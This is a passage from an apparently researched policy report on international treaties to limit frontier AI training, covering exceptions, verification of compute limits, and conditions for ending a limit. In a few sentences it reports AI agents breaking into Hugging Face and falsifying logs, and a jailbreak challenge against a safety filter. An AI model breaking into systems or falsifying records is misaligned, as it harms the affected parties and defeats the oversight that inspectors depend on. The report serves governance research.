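Some exceptions came with conditions. Czechoslovakia could restrict exports of hop shoots, but it promised not to restrict them to any country that protected the name of Czechoslovak hops. Germany, Austria and Hungary accepted its restriction on quartzite, a rock used to line furnaces, only because it promised to keep their existing export quotas. Drafters also defined some goods narrowly. Portugal's exception for raw cork did not cover scrap cork, shavings or sheets.

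Enforcement was weaker. Any party could take a legal dispute about the convention to the international court or to arbitration, but disputes about Articles 4, 5 or 6 could go there only if both sides had agreed. A state accused of abusing an exception could therefore usually keep the case out of court. The other parties' main remedy was to leave, which would weaken the convention for everyone, not only the abuser.

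The convention also excluded goods made in prisons and any colonies that a party chose to leave out. The parties dealt with hides and bones in two separate agreements. Governments that might have asked for exceptions on those materials did not, but they could have done so if the separate agreements had failed. AI negotiators could treat military systems the same way, excluding them from the main treaty only once a second agreement covered them.

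The convention shows how carefully governments can write exceptions. It hardly came into operation, for reasons related to its ratification, so it doesn't show how well they work. Later agreements provide better evidence of that.

### Military work and national security

Existing AI law mostly excludes defence. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which governments began signing in September 2024, does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still comply with international law. The party does not need anyone's approval for this exclusion and does not have to notify anyone. The convention also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In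 a treaty on frontier training, the same clause would exclude the training that the treaty was meant to govern.

The EU's AI Act excludes systems marketed or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If a military system is used for civilian work, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. This test is reasonable for a missile-guidance system but much less useful for a frontier model, because the same weights can serve an army and an online shop, and the developer doesn't have to choose between them before training. In July 2025, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a treaty exempted military training, any of these companies could try to present its next large run as defence work.

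The strictest AI drafts have no military exclusion. Miotti would prohibit military as well as civilian systems above the cap. Scher and colleagues would apply their training limits to military training too, and expect inspectors to encounter classified training data, with rules against copying or disclosing it. This would close the largest gap, but defence ministries would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most secret sites. A treaty could instead cover all training and exclude only the military *use* of lawfully trained models. Armed forces could then adopt existing models without reporting what they did with them, but they could not build a larger one. This compromise would help keep military operations secret, but it would do less to protect secret facilities because governments would still have to disclose their military clusters.

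Trade law has long had a security exception. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, if the action relates to nuclear material, military supplies, or war and other emergencies in international relations. In 1975, Sweden justified import quotas on shoes by arguing that it needed a shoe industry to supply its population and army in a crisis. Other governments were sceptical, but none brought a case, and for decades no panel ruled on how far a government could judge its own security measures.

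The first ruling came in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that a World Trade Organization panel had no power to review a security measure, and the United States, though not a party to the dispute, took the same view. The panel disagreed and decided that a government may define its own security interests, but must do so in good faith, and that the measure must have a plausible connection with those interests. Whether a war or emergency exists is a question of fact for the panel. Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly met the requirement of a war or emergency.

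In December 2022, panels applied similar reasoning to the 2018 US tariffs on steel and aluminium and found no emergency that could justify them. The US government rejected the rulings and appealed to the organization's Appellate Body. That body had no members left because the United States had blocked appointments, so the rulings did not take effect. Outside review can therefore expose a weak security claim, but it may not stop a powerful government from acting on that claim.

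If an AI treaty used the same wording, even an effective court would not help much. The United States and China could each cite their rivalry as the emergency, and a panel might well agree. Drafters would do better to exempt a defined activity, such as running an existing model on a military network, than to exempt any activity with a security motive.

The nuclear safeguards system shows how a little-noticed exception can become important decades later. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept international safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection, on all nuclear material in peaceful use. But the treaty does not forbid them to run submarines on nuclear reactors. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, drafted in the early 1970s, lets a state take material out of ordinary safeguards for a permitted military use. The state must tell the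 International Atomic Energy Agency how much material it is removing, agree on arrangements with the agency, promise not to make weapons with the material, and put it back under safeguards when the military use ends.

For about half a century, no state used the clause. Canada planned in 1987 to buy nuclear submarines but dropped the plan two years later. In 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States announced that Australia would acquire them. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. By outside estimates, one reactor holds several hundred kilograms, while the agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Australia has offered extra assurances that it will receive the reactors sealed and will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel itself. Critics worry less about Australia than about the next applicant, which could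 ask for the same freedom without offering the same assurances. Brazil is building its own nuclear submarine, and Iran has told the agency it intends to develop naval reactors.

An AI treaty could create a similar problem with an exception for, say, "defensive cyber training" that no party planned to use at first. The drafters could require the parties to approve the detailed terms before anyone used it, or let the exception lapse after five unused years. Otherwise the first government to use it would probably write the terms, and later governments would cite them.

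### Small runs, research and released weights

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows training below 10²² FLOP without permission. This works like a general exception, but it relies on a numerical threshold rather than a judgement about motive. The obvious way to abuse it is to split a large project into many small ones. A hundred runs just below 10²² FLOP would together use almost 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer could try to combine the resulting models. An aggregation rule would count runs together if they contributed to the same final model. The draft also forbids owners of small sets of chips to network them into larger clusters or rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring.

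For larger runs, Scher and colleagues let the treaty's technical body grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director considers safe. Some of these runs could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP ban threshold under supervision, while others below it would get a presumption of approval. The United States and China could each veto an exception, which makes it hard for either to exempt its own project, but they could trade approvals for the projects they favour. The article sets no total quantity or expiry date for these exceptions, so the list could grow for as long as both governments agreed.

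Exceptions by purpose also depend on whether a model's abilities will stay within that purpose. A system trained only on heart scans is unlikely to write computer viruses, but a "medical" model trained on most of the internet's text so that it can talk to patients would be a general model with extra medical knowledge. An exception could limit the training data and outputs as well as the stated aim, and an inspector could check these limits against the developer's files.

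Research on safety is harder to confine. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They saw it partly as a step towards making AI follow human wishes. The method later helped turn language models into ChatGPT, and so contributed to the commercial race that many safety researchers now want to slow. An exception for any work that researchers honestly call safety research would have covered the 2017 work.

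Whaling shows the risk of letting governments grant themselves research exceptions. The 1946 whaling convention allows a government to issue its own permits to kill whales for science. After a moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the 1980s, Japan used such permits to continue hunting, and the meat went on sale. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not "for purposes of scientific research". In the years the court examined, the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced very few scientific papers. Japan ended that programme, started another with smaller catches, and left the whaling commission in 2019. The court had compared the number of whales with what the stated research needed, and parties to an AI treaty could apply the same test to computation. If a safety experiment needs a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, an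 exemption for 10²⁵ is hard to justify as science.

The Mint article suggests "scientific preserves" for a hardwired pause, which would limit exempt research to certain places where users would have to declare their workloads openly. Outsiders would know where the exempt work took place and could count the chips, but they would still have to control what left the site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a state might do forbidden research on a secret cluster and then use monitored clusters for the larger training run. A state could instead do the research legally at a preserve if the staff there took a more efficient method home. Publishing the methods would end this private advantage, but it would also make them available to everyone, including countries outside the agreement.

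Developers who release their weights openly may also seek an exception. The EU's AI Act frees providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Openness lets outside researchers study a model and small companies adapt it, but it does not make a dangerous model safer, and the developer cannot withdraw the model after release.

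According to the Center for American Progress, the American government exempted Chinese open-weight models from its nonpublic framework for frontier AI after domestic technology companies objected to action against them. Chinese models therefore face fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones, some of which the government kept off the market for weeks. American companies that use cheap Chinese models benefit, but American developers must compete with products exempt from the rules they must follow. A treaty that exempted open-weight training could also let developers escape its cap by promising to release their models.

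### One exempt project for everyone

Several proposals would exempt a single international project from restrictions that apply to everyone else. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at roughly human level across a wide range of tasks. Member states would ban advanced AI development outside the consortium and share the benefits of its work.

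Miotti's draft treaty of the same year does not explicitly include this exemption, but its planned international agency would research "highly powerful" AI systems and learn how to control them. The treaty's duties fall on states, so it is unclear whether the agency could train above the cap. The agency could also lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it was able to build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. It would then be assessing its own work and would have a strong institutional interest in the result.

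Supporters of exempting a joint project can argue that a ban without one could be hard to end safely. If nobody may train a more capable model, researchers can test safety methods only on weaker ones, and those methods may fail when capability rises. A joint project could raise capability slowly, with safety staff from many countries able to stop it. Governments might also find it easier to close their national projects if they had a share in the joint one, because no rival could then gain the technology alone. If a country secretly broke the ban, the others would not necessarily start far behind it.

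Critics reply that an AI system that escapes control is as dangerous in an international laboratory as in an American or Chinese one. They add that if training just above the cap is safe, governments will want to exceed it for their own important projects, and that if it may be fatal, the consortium should not do it either. A ban without exceptions is easier to defend in public, because no government has to explain why others may take a risk that its own companies may not.

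A cap can include a safety margin, as the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues does, and this partly resolves the dilemma. Some training above such a cap could be acceptable under close supervision even though it would be unsafe to allow everywhere. But nobody knows how wide the margin is, and a project meant to keep advancing would eventually use it up.

Leaks are a more practical problem. In the 1970s, the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the uranium-enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where they helped the country build nuclear weapons, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An AI consortium would employ people from rival countries by design. Stolen model weights would be easier to carry than centrifuge designs and, with enough chips, could be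 used immediately. The host government could also seize the whole project.

It is also unclear who would control the AI that a successful consortium built. That AI would be the most capable in the world, with no competitor, and the consortium's board would include governments that disagree on most issues. Equal votes would give small members a say over a technology that the United States and China had largely paid for. If the largest contributors had vetoes instead, they could block the sharing of the technology with other members.

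Scher and colleagues list a global project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions, together with years of success in safety research and strong controls on misuse, whereas MAGIC would be exempt from the start. Their order seems better because it gives governments time to agree on who controls the project and to use research below the cap first. Somebody would still have to make the hardest decision, which is whether the project could safely begin.

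### Methyl bromide and yearly quantities

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, probably has the best record of shrinking an exception. It covers methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying gas that farmers applied to sterilise soil and millers applied to kill insects. Developed countries agreed to stop producing and importing the gas by 2005, and developing countries by 2015, with an exemption for "critical uses".

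A government had to nominate each use, for example on tomato fields or in flour mills, and show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt the market and that growers had no feasible alternative. It also had to show that they were minimising emissions, that existing stocks were insufficient and that a programme was looking for substitutes. A technical committee reviewed the request, and the parties then approved a quantity for a particular year, so the government had to apply again the next year.

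In the first round, the United States asked for such a large allowance that the parties could not agree at their regular meeting in 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary one in March 2004. The American allowance fell steadily after that.

| Year | US critical-use allowance (tonnes) | Share of US use in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 21% |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 8% |
| 2014 | 442 | 1.7% |
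| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% |

The United States requested no critical-use allowance of methyl bromide for 2017. This was partly because farmers had found other chemicals and methods, and partly because the allowance had to be renewed every year. Renewal made each new alternative a reason for a smaller allowance, and growers knew that they could not rely on the gas forever.

A comparison within the same treaty supports this. The parties exempted methyl bromide treatments for quarantine and for goods just before shipment from the phase-out, without setting a cap or requiring yearly approval. Global consumption for those uses stayed around 10,000 tonnes a year for long periods, and they came to account for most of the remaining use worldwide. The difference is not all due to drafting, since pest control at borders may have had fewer substitutes.

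The quotas also had a legal weakness. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for allowing more methyl bromide than the parties' decisions permitted. In 2006, a federal appeals court held that it could not enforce those decisions as law because the parties had made them after the United States ratified the treaty. For yearly quotas to bind AI developers, each country's domestic law would need to give the quotas legal effect.

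For AI, the equivalent would be a yearly training allowance for a named facility and purpose. The applicant would have to show that existing models and smaller runs could not serve that purpose. A farmer needs newly produced gas for each treatment, but a developer can train one model under an exemption and use it for years after the exemption ends.

### Ten parties and three exempt facilities

Suppose ten states agree to allow no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP for five years. Within that limit, each of them uses 10²⁶ FLOP a year, spread over many runs, for a total of 10²⁷. Three parties also obtain an exception for one facility each. Every facility has 40,000 H100s, which can perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40% of full speed. The calculation is:

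share outside the cap = exempt computation ÷ (exempt computation + capped computation)

Only three of the ten parties have an exception, and each has only one building on the list. But in one year those three facilities can perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with 10²⁷ FLOP of training under the cap, so 60% of the training (1.5 ÷ 2.5) can take place outside the limit.

The parties could give each facility a quota of 10²⁶ FLOP a year, or let the exceptions expire after two years, or do both. If the facilities stop training when their exception expires and all else stays the same, the five-year totals are:

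| Rule for the three facilities | Exempt FLOP over five years | Capped FLOP over five years | Share outside the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quota, no expiry | 7.5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 60% |
| Expiry after two years | 3 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 38% |
| Quota of 10²⁶ a year each | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 23% |
| Quota and expiry | 6 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 11% |

The first row assumes that the facilities never grow. If an exception names a site but not its size, the owner can keep adding chips. Doubling the chips every year would bring the exempt total to about 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP over five years and raise the share outside the cap to 90%. A quota prevents this no matter how many chips the owner buys.

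The share also does not show how large the largest run could be, which may matter more for safety. Without a quota, one facility could spend a whole year on a single run 50 times the cap. With only an expiry date, it could spend both years on a run 100 times the cap, and the deadline would give it a reason to do so. The yearly quota limits the largest run to ten times the cap, or twenty if the owner may combine two years' allowances. The treaty should therefore forbid carrying unused computation forward, and it could add a lower ceiling for any one exempt run.

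An expiry date does not settle what happens to models that the facilities have already trained. If the owners may keep selling them, two years of exemption could give the three exempt countries a lasting advantage over the other seven. The parties could require the owners to seal the weights when the exception ends, or to share access with the other countries on agreed terms. Sealing would protect the cap better, but a government that had asked for the exception to build a medical or defence model would be unlikely to agree to stop using it after two years. The drafters would have to decide this before the facilities started training, while the three governments still needed the others' consent.

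## Checking compliance with each kind of obligation

Each kind of clause requires a different check. A party that has promised notice must show that its notices are accurate and complete. Under a standstill, it must show that no forbidden run is under way. If it has an exception, it must show that the exempt facility does only what the exception allows. A quota for that facility is of little use unless other governments can check how much it trains and for what purpose.

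*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared from undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors check that the owner's account is accurate and that the models, data and code have the required properties. For undeclared computing, they look for unexplained activity in known data centres and for unreported data centres. All three clauses need this search, since a secret site can be used to violate any of them.

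### Finding and counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Governments would first report where their AI chips are. Inspectors would then visit, compare serial numbers with the register, install cameras and watch the exits. Owners would record every later sale or move. New chips would enter the register at the factory.

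Inspectors don't need to look at every chip. If they pick entries from the register at random and ask to see each one,

chance of missing a shortfall = (1 − share missing)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of chips they check. If 400 of a site's 40,000 chips had gone, a check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of exposing the gap.

Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer coded messages from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else.

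Supply-chain accounting compares the chips that factories have made with those that owners declare. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million frontier chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough effort to trace owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The sites in Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres hold only 15% of all frontier chips.

A million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt of electricity, far too much to hide. A data centre's demand also hardly changes between day and night, which makes it stand out in a utility's records, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection comes from an image classifier that missed all four smaller data centres in its sample. They could not rule out that a government deliberately concealing a site could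 hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

A hidden site matters more when the treaty's compute ceiling is lower. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but less than three days to reach 10²⁴. Small and distributed runs make any threshold harder to enforce, because they leave less for an inspector to notice in each place.

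### Checking what the chips have done

A chip count doesn't show what the chips are doing, so the owner could also keep a register of every large job, with saved copies of the model and the data and settings needed to repeat the work. Inspectors would choose random stretches of these jobs, run them again in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results with the owner's records.

Inspectors would then add up the computation they had confirmed and subtract it from the most the site could have done. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, the site passes. This method, called compute accounting, is inexact because chips often repeat operations to save memory. A run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, and the inspectors have to decide whether the difference has a legitimate explanation.

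*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to stop owners from rewriting the register afterwards. A device would capture all traffic into and out of a data centre and keep a time-stamped hash of it, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. The owner would later have to show that the declared jobs match the hashes. The method does not address undeclared sites.

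Other checks need no access to code. For example, owners could wire chips into groups of about 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links would hinder large training runs, in which groups must exchange enormous numbers of corrections to the model, but would still let the chips answer users in text, which needs little traffic. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras. The limit might also hinder lawful services that handle images or video, and better training methods could make it less effective.

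Inspectors could also read the code briefly while recording the site's normal pattern of power use, then monitor only the power use afterwards. They would need to check the code again if that pattern changed. Switching chips off is the simplest way to prove they are not training, but it also ends every useful service they provide.

### Staff as a source of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover the whole task. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

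Employees can expose a false declaration only if they know what their employer declared. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees see some declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Even so, a small, loyal team on a secret state project might never produce a whistleblower, and its members could rehearse their answers for an interview.

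If a treaty restricts research, these sources become much more important, because some research uses too few chips for any chip count to detect. About half of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop, according to a study cited in the same paper.

A treaty can also let its members demand an inspection of any suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, and the host may not refuse. No member has ever used it, so those designing an AI treaty would have little experience to draw on.

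### What is ready now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates each method's feasibility and estimates how long it would take to prepare.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed | What inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical count | High | Under 1 year | Entry to data centres |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | Entry and cameras, no code |
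| Switching chips off | High | Under 1 year | Power readings |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year | Contact with staff |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year | Records of chip use |
| Power patterns matched to approved jobs | High | Under 2 years | Temporary sight of code |
| Location reports from chips | High | 2–4 years | Secure keys in the chips |
| Re-running declared jobs | Medium | 1–5 years | Code and data, in a trusted data centre |
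| Tamper-proof devices that monitor or restrict chips | Medium | 2–5 years | New hardware at each site |

These estimates date from November 2024. Writing in 2025, Baker and colleagues still expected that a determined state could get around the hardware layers until researchers made substantial progress. They note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data and keys. Design flaws in a chip are often impossible to repair after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

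*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, but inspection takes a lot of labour and cannot by itself monitor a site continuously. A stricter audit, with destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, was not yet feasible.

Governments can also prepare before they agree on any limit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. IFP proposes using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures.

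### Whole-Lab Inspection

Greater access can often make up for immature technology. Choussat and Khoja (2026) take this idea furthest in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. Under their Whole-Lab Inspection proposal, published in August, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk through offices and data centres, question employees and examine equipment. They could also read, but not change, the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

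Choussat and Khoja argue that the proposal needs no new invention because the companies already collect most of this information. Many record employees' screens and keystrokes, and they keep logs of experiments to manage their computing budgets. Inspectors could use AI agents to search the material and then follow up on anything suspicious themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses resident inspectors and has stationed them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

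Because inspectors would see the work itself, they could enforce rules that depend on more than a FLOP count. To enforce restrictions on AI systems that do AI research, they would look first at the jobs using the most computation and ask what each was for. They could also check how long agents work without supervision, or read post-training datasets to see whether a company was making its model better at medical diagnosis or at computer hacking.

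To detect hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja propose requiring the main chip producers to hand over production and sales records, comparing these records with declared computing, and using satellite images and electricity data as a further precaution. They believe this kind of inspection could support a slowdown for many years while governments develop better tools.

The drawback is that each company would become transparent to auditors from a rival country. Choussat and Khoja consider this drawback minor because determined states can steal the companies' secrets anyway. Employees change jobs, breakthroughs circulate on internal chat systems, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks.

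### Is low-technology inspection enough?

Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, puts more weight on technology, which it says would let the two countries pace automated AI development without naive trust. Choussat and Khoja argue that governments needn't wait for such technology, which they don't claim is ready. They seem to be right about large, declared sites, because it would be very hard to run 40,000 chips for three months without the inspectors in the building noticing.

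The comparison with nuclear arms control is weaker. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. That precedent supports counting chips much better than it supports reading a rival's code.

The argument about theft is also overstated. An inspector with access to the whole code repository could study a method at leisure, while a spy may get only part of it after months of work. A government that, like Trump, is reluctant to open up while it is ahead would see Whole-Lab Inspection as giving away its lead.

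Leaks from inspections of declared sites could also weaken the treaty by making undeclared sites more dangerous. Suppose an inspector took home a method that cut the computation needed to train a given model to a third. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could then do the equivalent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a little over three months, instead of nine and a half.

Drafters can limit what inspectors learn in several ways. Inspectors could live on site with restricted contact with home. An AI reviewer could read all the code and report only possible breaches, though both governments would have to trust it and be sure it saw everything. Baker and colleagues propose jointly guarded computing clusters for the most sensitive checks. The inspecting side would supply and protect the machines, while the host would supervise their use and control what information left the room.

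Company records are another weak point, since a government could order staff to keep forbidden work off the monitored systems. AI agents can also falsify logs, as those that broke into Hugging Face in July did. Inspectors would therefore need independent evidence, such as power readings they take themselves.

They would also need the kind of experts that governments have barely begun to hire. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the main US federal AI-testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no single equivalent and divides oversight among several agencies.

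Low-technology inspection is probably good enough for a standstill of a year or two with a high compute ceiling, because hidden chips have less time to run. A standstill that lasts decades, with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, needs much better detection than anyone has demonstrated.

### One site under three clauses

Consider again the declared data centre with 40,000 H100s and a planned run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days.

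Under a notification clause, inspectors can check a reported 90-day run by counting the chips and reading the electricity meter, without access to the code. The site should draw about 40 megawatts during the run. If it draws that much for 150 days, the same chips could have performed about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the owner would have to explain the extra use. It is harder to show that the owner has reported every run, because the 90 days cover only a quarter of the year. The owner would have to give at least a general account of the other nine months.

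Suppose a standstill forbids runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but lets the company keep serving users. The site can perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so a forbidden run would take up at least a fifth of its work. If a fifth of the records were false, 14 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding a false one, provided each check was reliable. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a forbidden run could take up as little as 0.2% of the work, and inspectors would need about 1,500 checks for the same chance of finding a false record.

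Alternatively, the owner could divide the chips into 313 groups of up to 128 and reveal no code. One group would need about 60 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than eight months, so a strict ceiling would need smaller groups or further checks.

Finally, suppose the site has an exception for medical models, with a quota of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. The planned run is over the quota, so the owner must first cut it by a sixth. Inspectors then have to confirm the total and establish that the model is really medical. For that, they need to examine the training data and code, test the finished model and track where its weights go.

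| Clause | What the owner must show | Least it would have to disclose | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The notice is accurate and no run is missing | Chip count, power use, a general account of other work | Runs at undeclared sites |
| Standstill, site switched off | The chips are idle | Power readings | Chips elsewhere |
| Standstill, site still serving users | No run passes the ceiling | Network layout, or records of chip use | Training disguised as permitted work |
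| Exception | Training stays within the quota and purpose | Records, data, code and the finished model | General abilities in a "medical" model |

Exceptions are the most intrusive clauses to check, even though they let the owner do the most. Governments are likely to request them for the work they most want to keep secret, so drafters should settle the inspection terms before granting one.

Some existing ideas could reduce the disclosure. CSET's *AI Verification* describes "verification zone" inspections, which examine only the parts of a system that AI must not control, such as those that govern the use of force. An exempt site could similarly give inspectors access to its training cluster but not to nearby hospital records or military networks. For finished models, the UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential evaluations with Anthropic, using chips designed to keep both the model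 and the test questions private. The United States and China also planned to share ways of testing advanced systems at their November talks, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

The treaty must also specify what happens when the figures don't quite match. If inspectors cannot account for 3% of the site's computation over a year, the gap is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is well below a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP but enough for 15 training runs at a ceiling of 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate the particular discrepancy, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

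## Duration, relaxation and withdrawal

Drafters have to decide how long a limit on training lasts. They need one rule for loosening the limit for all parties and another for letting a single government leave early. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls a condition for raising the compute ceiling a relaxation condition. If it ends the agreement altogether, it is also a termination condition. Finke examined eight earlier arms-control and environmental regimes and found that none specified what success would bring it to an end. Their exit clauses mostly cover governments that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim.

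### Ways to end a limit

A fixed end date is the easiest condition to check. But the date arrives whether or not AI has become safer, and companies that expect no renewal can spend the last year buying chips and preparing runs. Governments can instead vote before the limit expires, but then much depends on what happens if they can't agree. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required a majority of its parties to decide, after 25 years, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Unusually, they could not choose to end it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. Members of the World Trade Organization, by contrast, needed a new consensus each time they extended their moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions.

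A council of experts could decide when the risk had fallen far enough. It might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and end the limit once the two estimates were close. Governments might still reject the council's decision, because some would accept more risk than others and some worry more about unemployment than extinction.

A narrower condition would require specific technical results. Finke compares this to the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Developers might have to prove that a system cannot produce certain outputs, identify the concepts inside a model completely enough to explain what it does, or show that a system withstands attack. In a 2025 trial that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers past a safety filter, and none succeeded on every test question.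 When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. A treaty condition based on such a test would have to specify who attacks the system and for how long.

Governments could also relax the limit after a period without serious AI incidents. But a good record with today's models is weak evidence about larger ones, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so the parties would have to decide which incidents count.

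Another possible condition for lifting the limit is the creation of a joint development project. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limit in force by staying out.

The parties can also start the limit now and let a new body set the conditions for relaxing it. Governments took a similar staged approach to protecting the ozone layer, although in that case they left the restrictions until later.

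Even if an agreement has no end condition, all the parties together can terminate it at any time under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 62 lets a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. Finke thinks the most likely such change is that a country outside the agreement gets a realistic chance to overtake its members. Drafters who had discussed that danger could hardly claim later that it was unforeseen, so they shouldn't rely on Article 62 to cover it.

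### Finke's grades and recommendation

Finke grades the options on four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether governments have really dealt with the danger, even when companies or opponents try to manipulate it. Verifiability is how easily the parties can agree that events satisfy the condition. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom each government keeps to change its mind. Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

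| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Joint development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
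| Conditions written later | – | – | High | Medium |

These judgements are qualitative, and some are debatable. For example, a "high" rating for the verifiability of an absence of incidents seems generous, because OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

Finke ranks accuracy as the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it. Progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only option with a high grade for accuracy. But nobody can yet specify how much progress is enough, so Finke would settle the wording later.

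The recommended agreement lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the agreement, which address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties decide whether to accept them. If they can't agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party can leave earlier on four months' notice if it cites extraordinary events.

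This gives a lot of power to any government that wants the limit to end. Finke assumes that the parties are China and the members of NATO, 33 governments in all. If all of them must approve both the conditions and the extension, any one of them can end the limit by refusing both. Finke suggests that a smaller group of parties could decide. Drafters could also copy the NPT and let the conference in year five choose only between longer and shorter extensions. A government that feared being trapped might then refuse to join.

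An unchanged ceiling would also loosen in the meantime, because better algorithms would allow more capable models under it. If algorithms improved threefold each year, it would loosen by a factor of 243 over five years. The new organisation would have to judge the risk of those models before it considered raising the ceiling.

### How much notice a leaver should give

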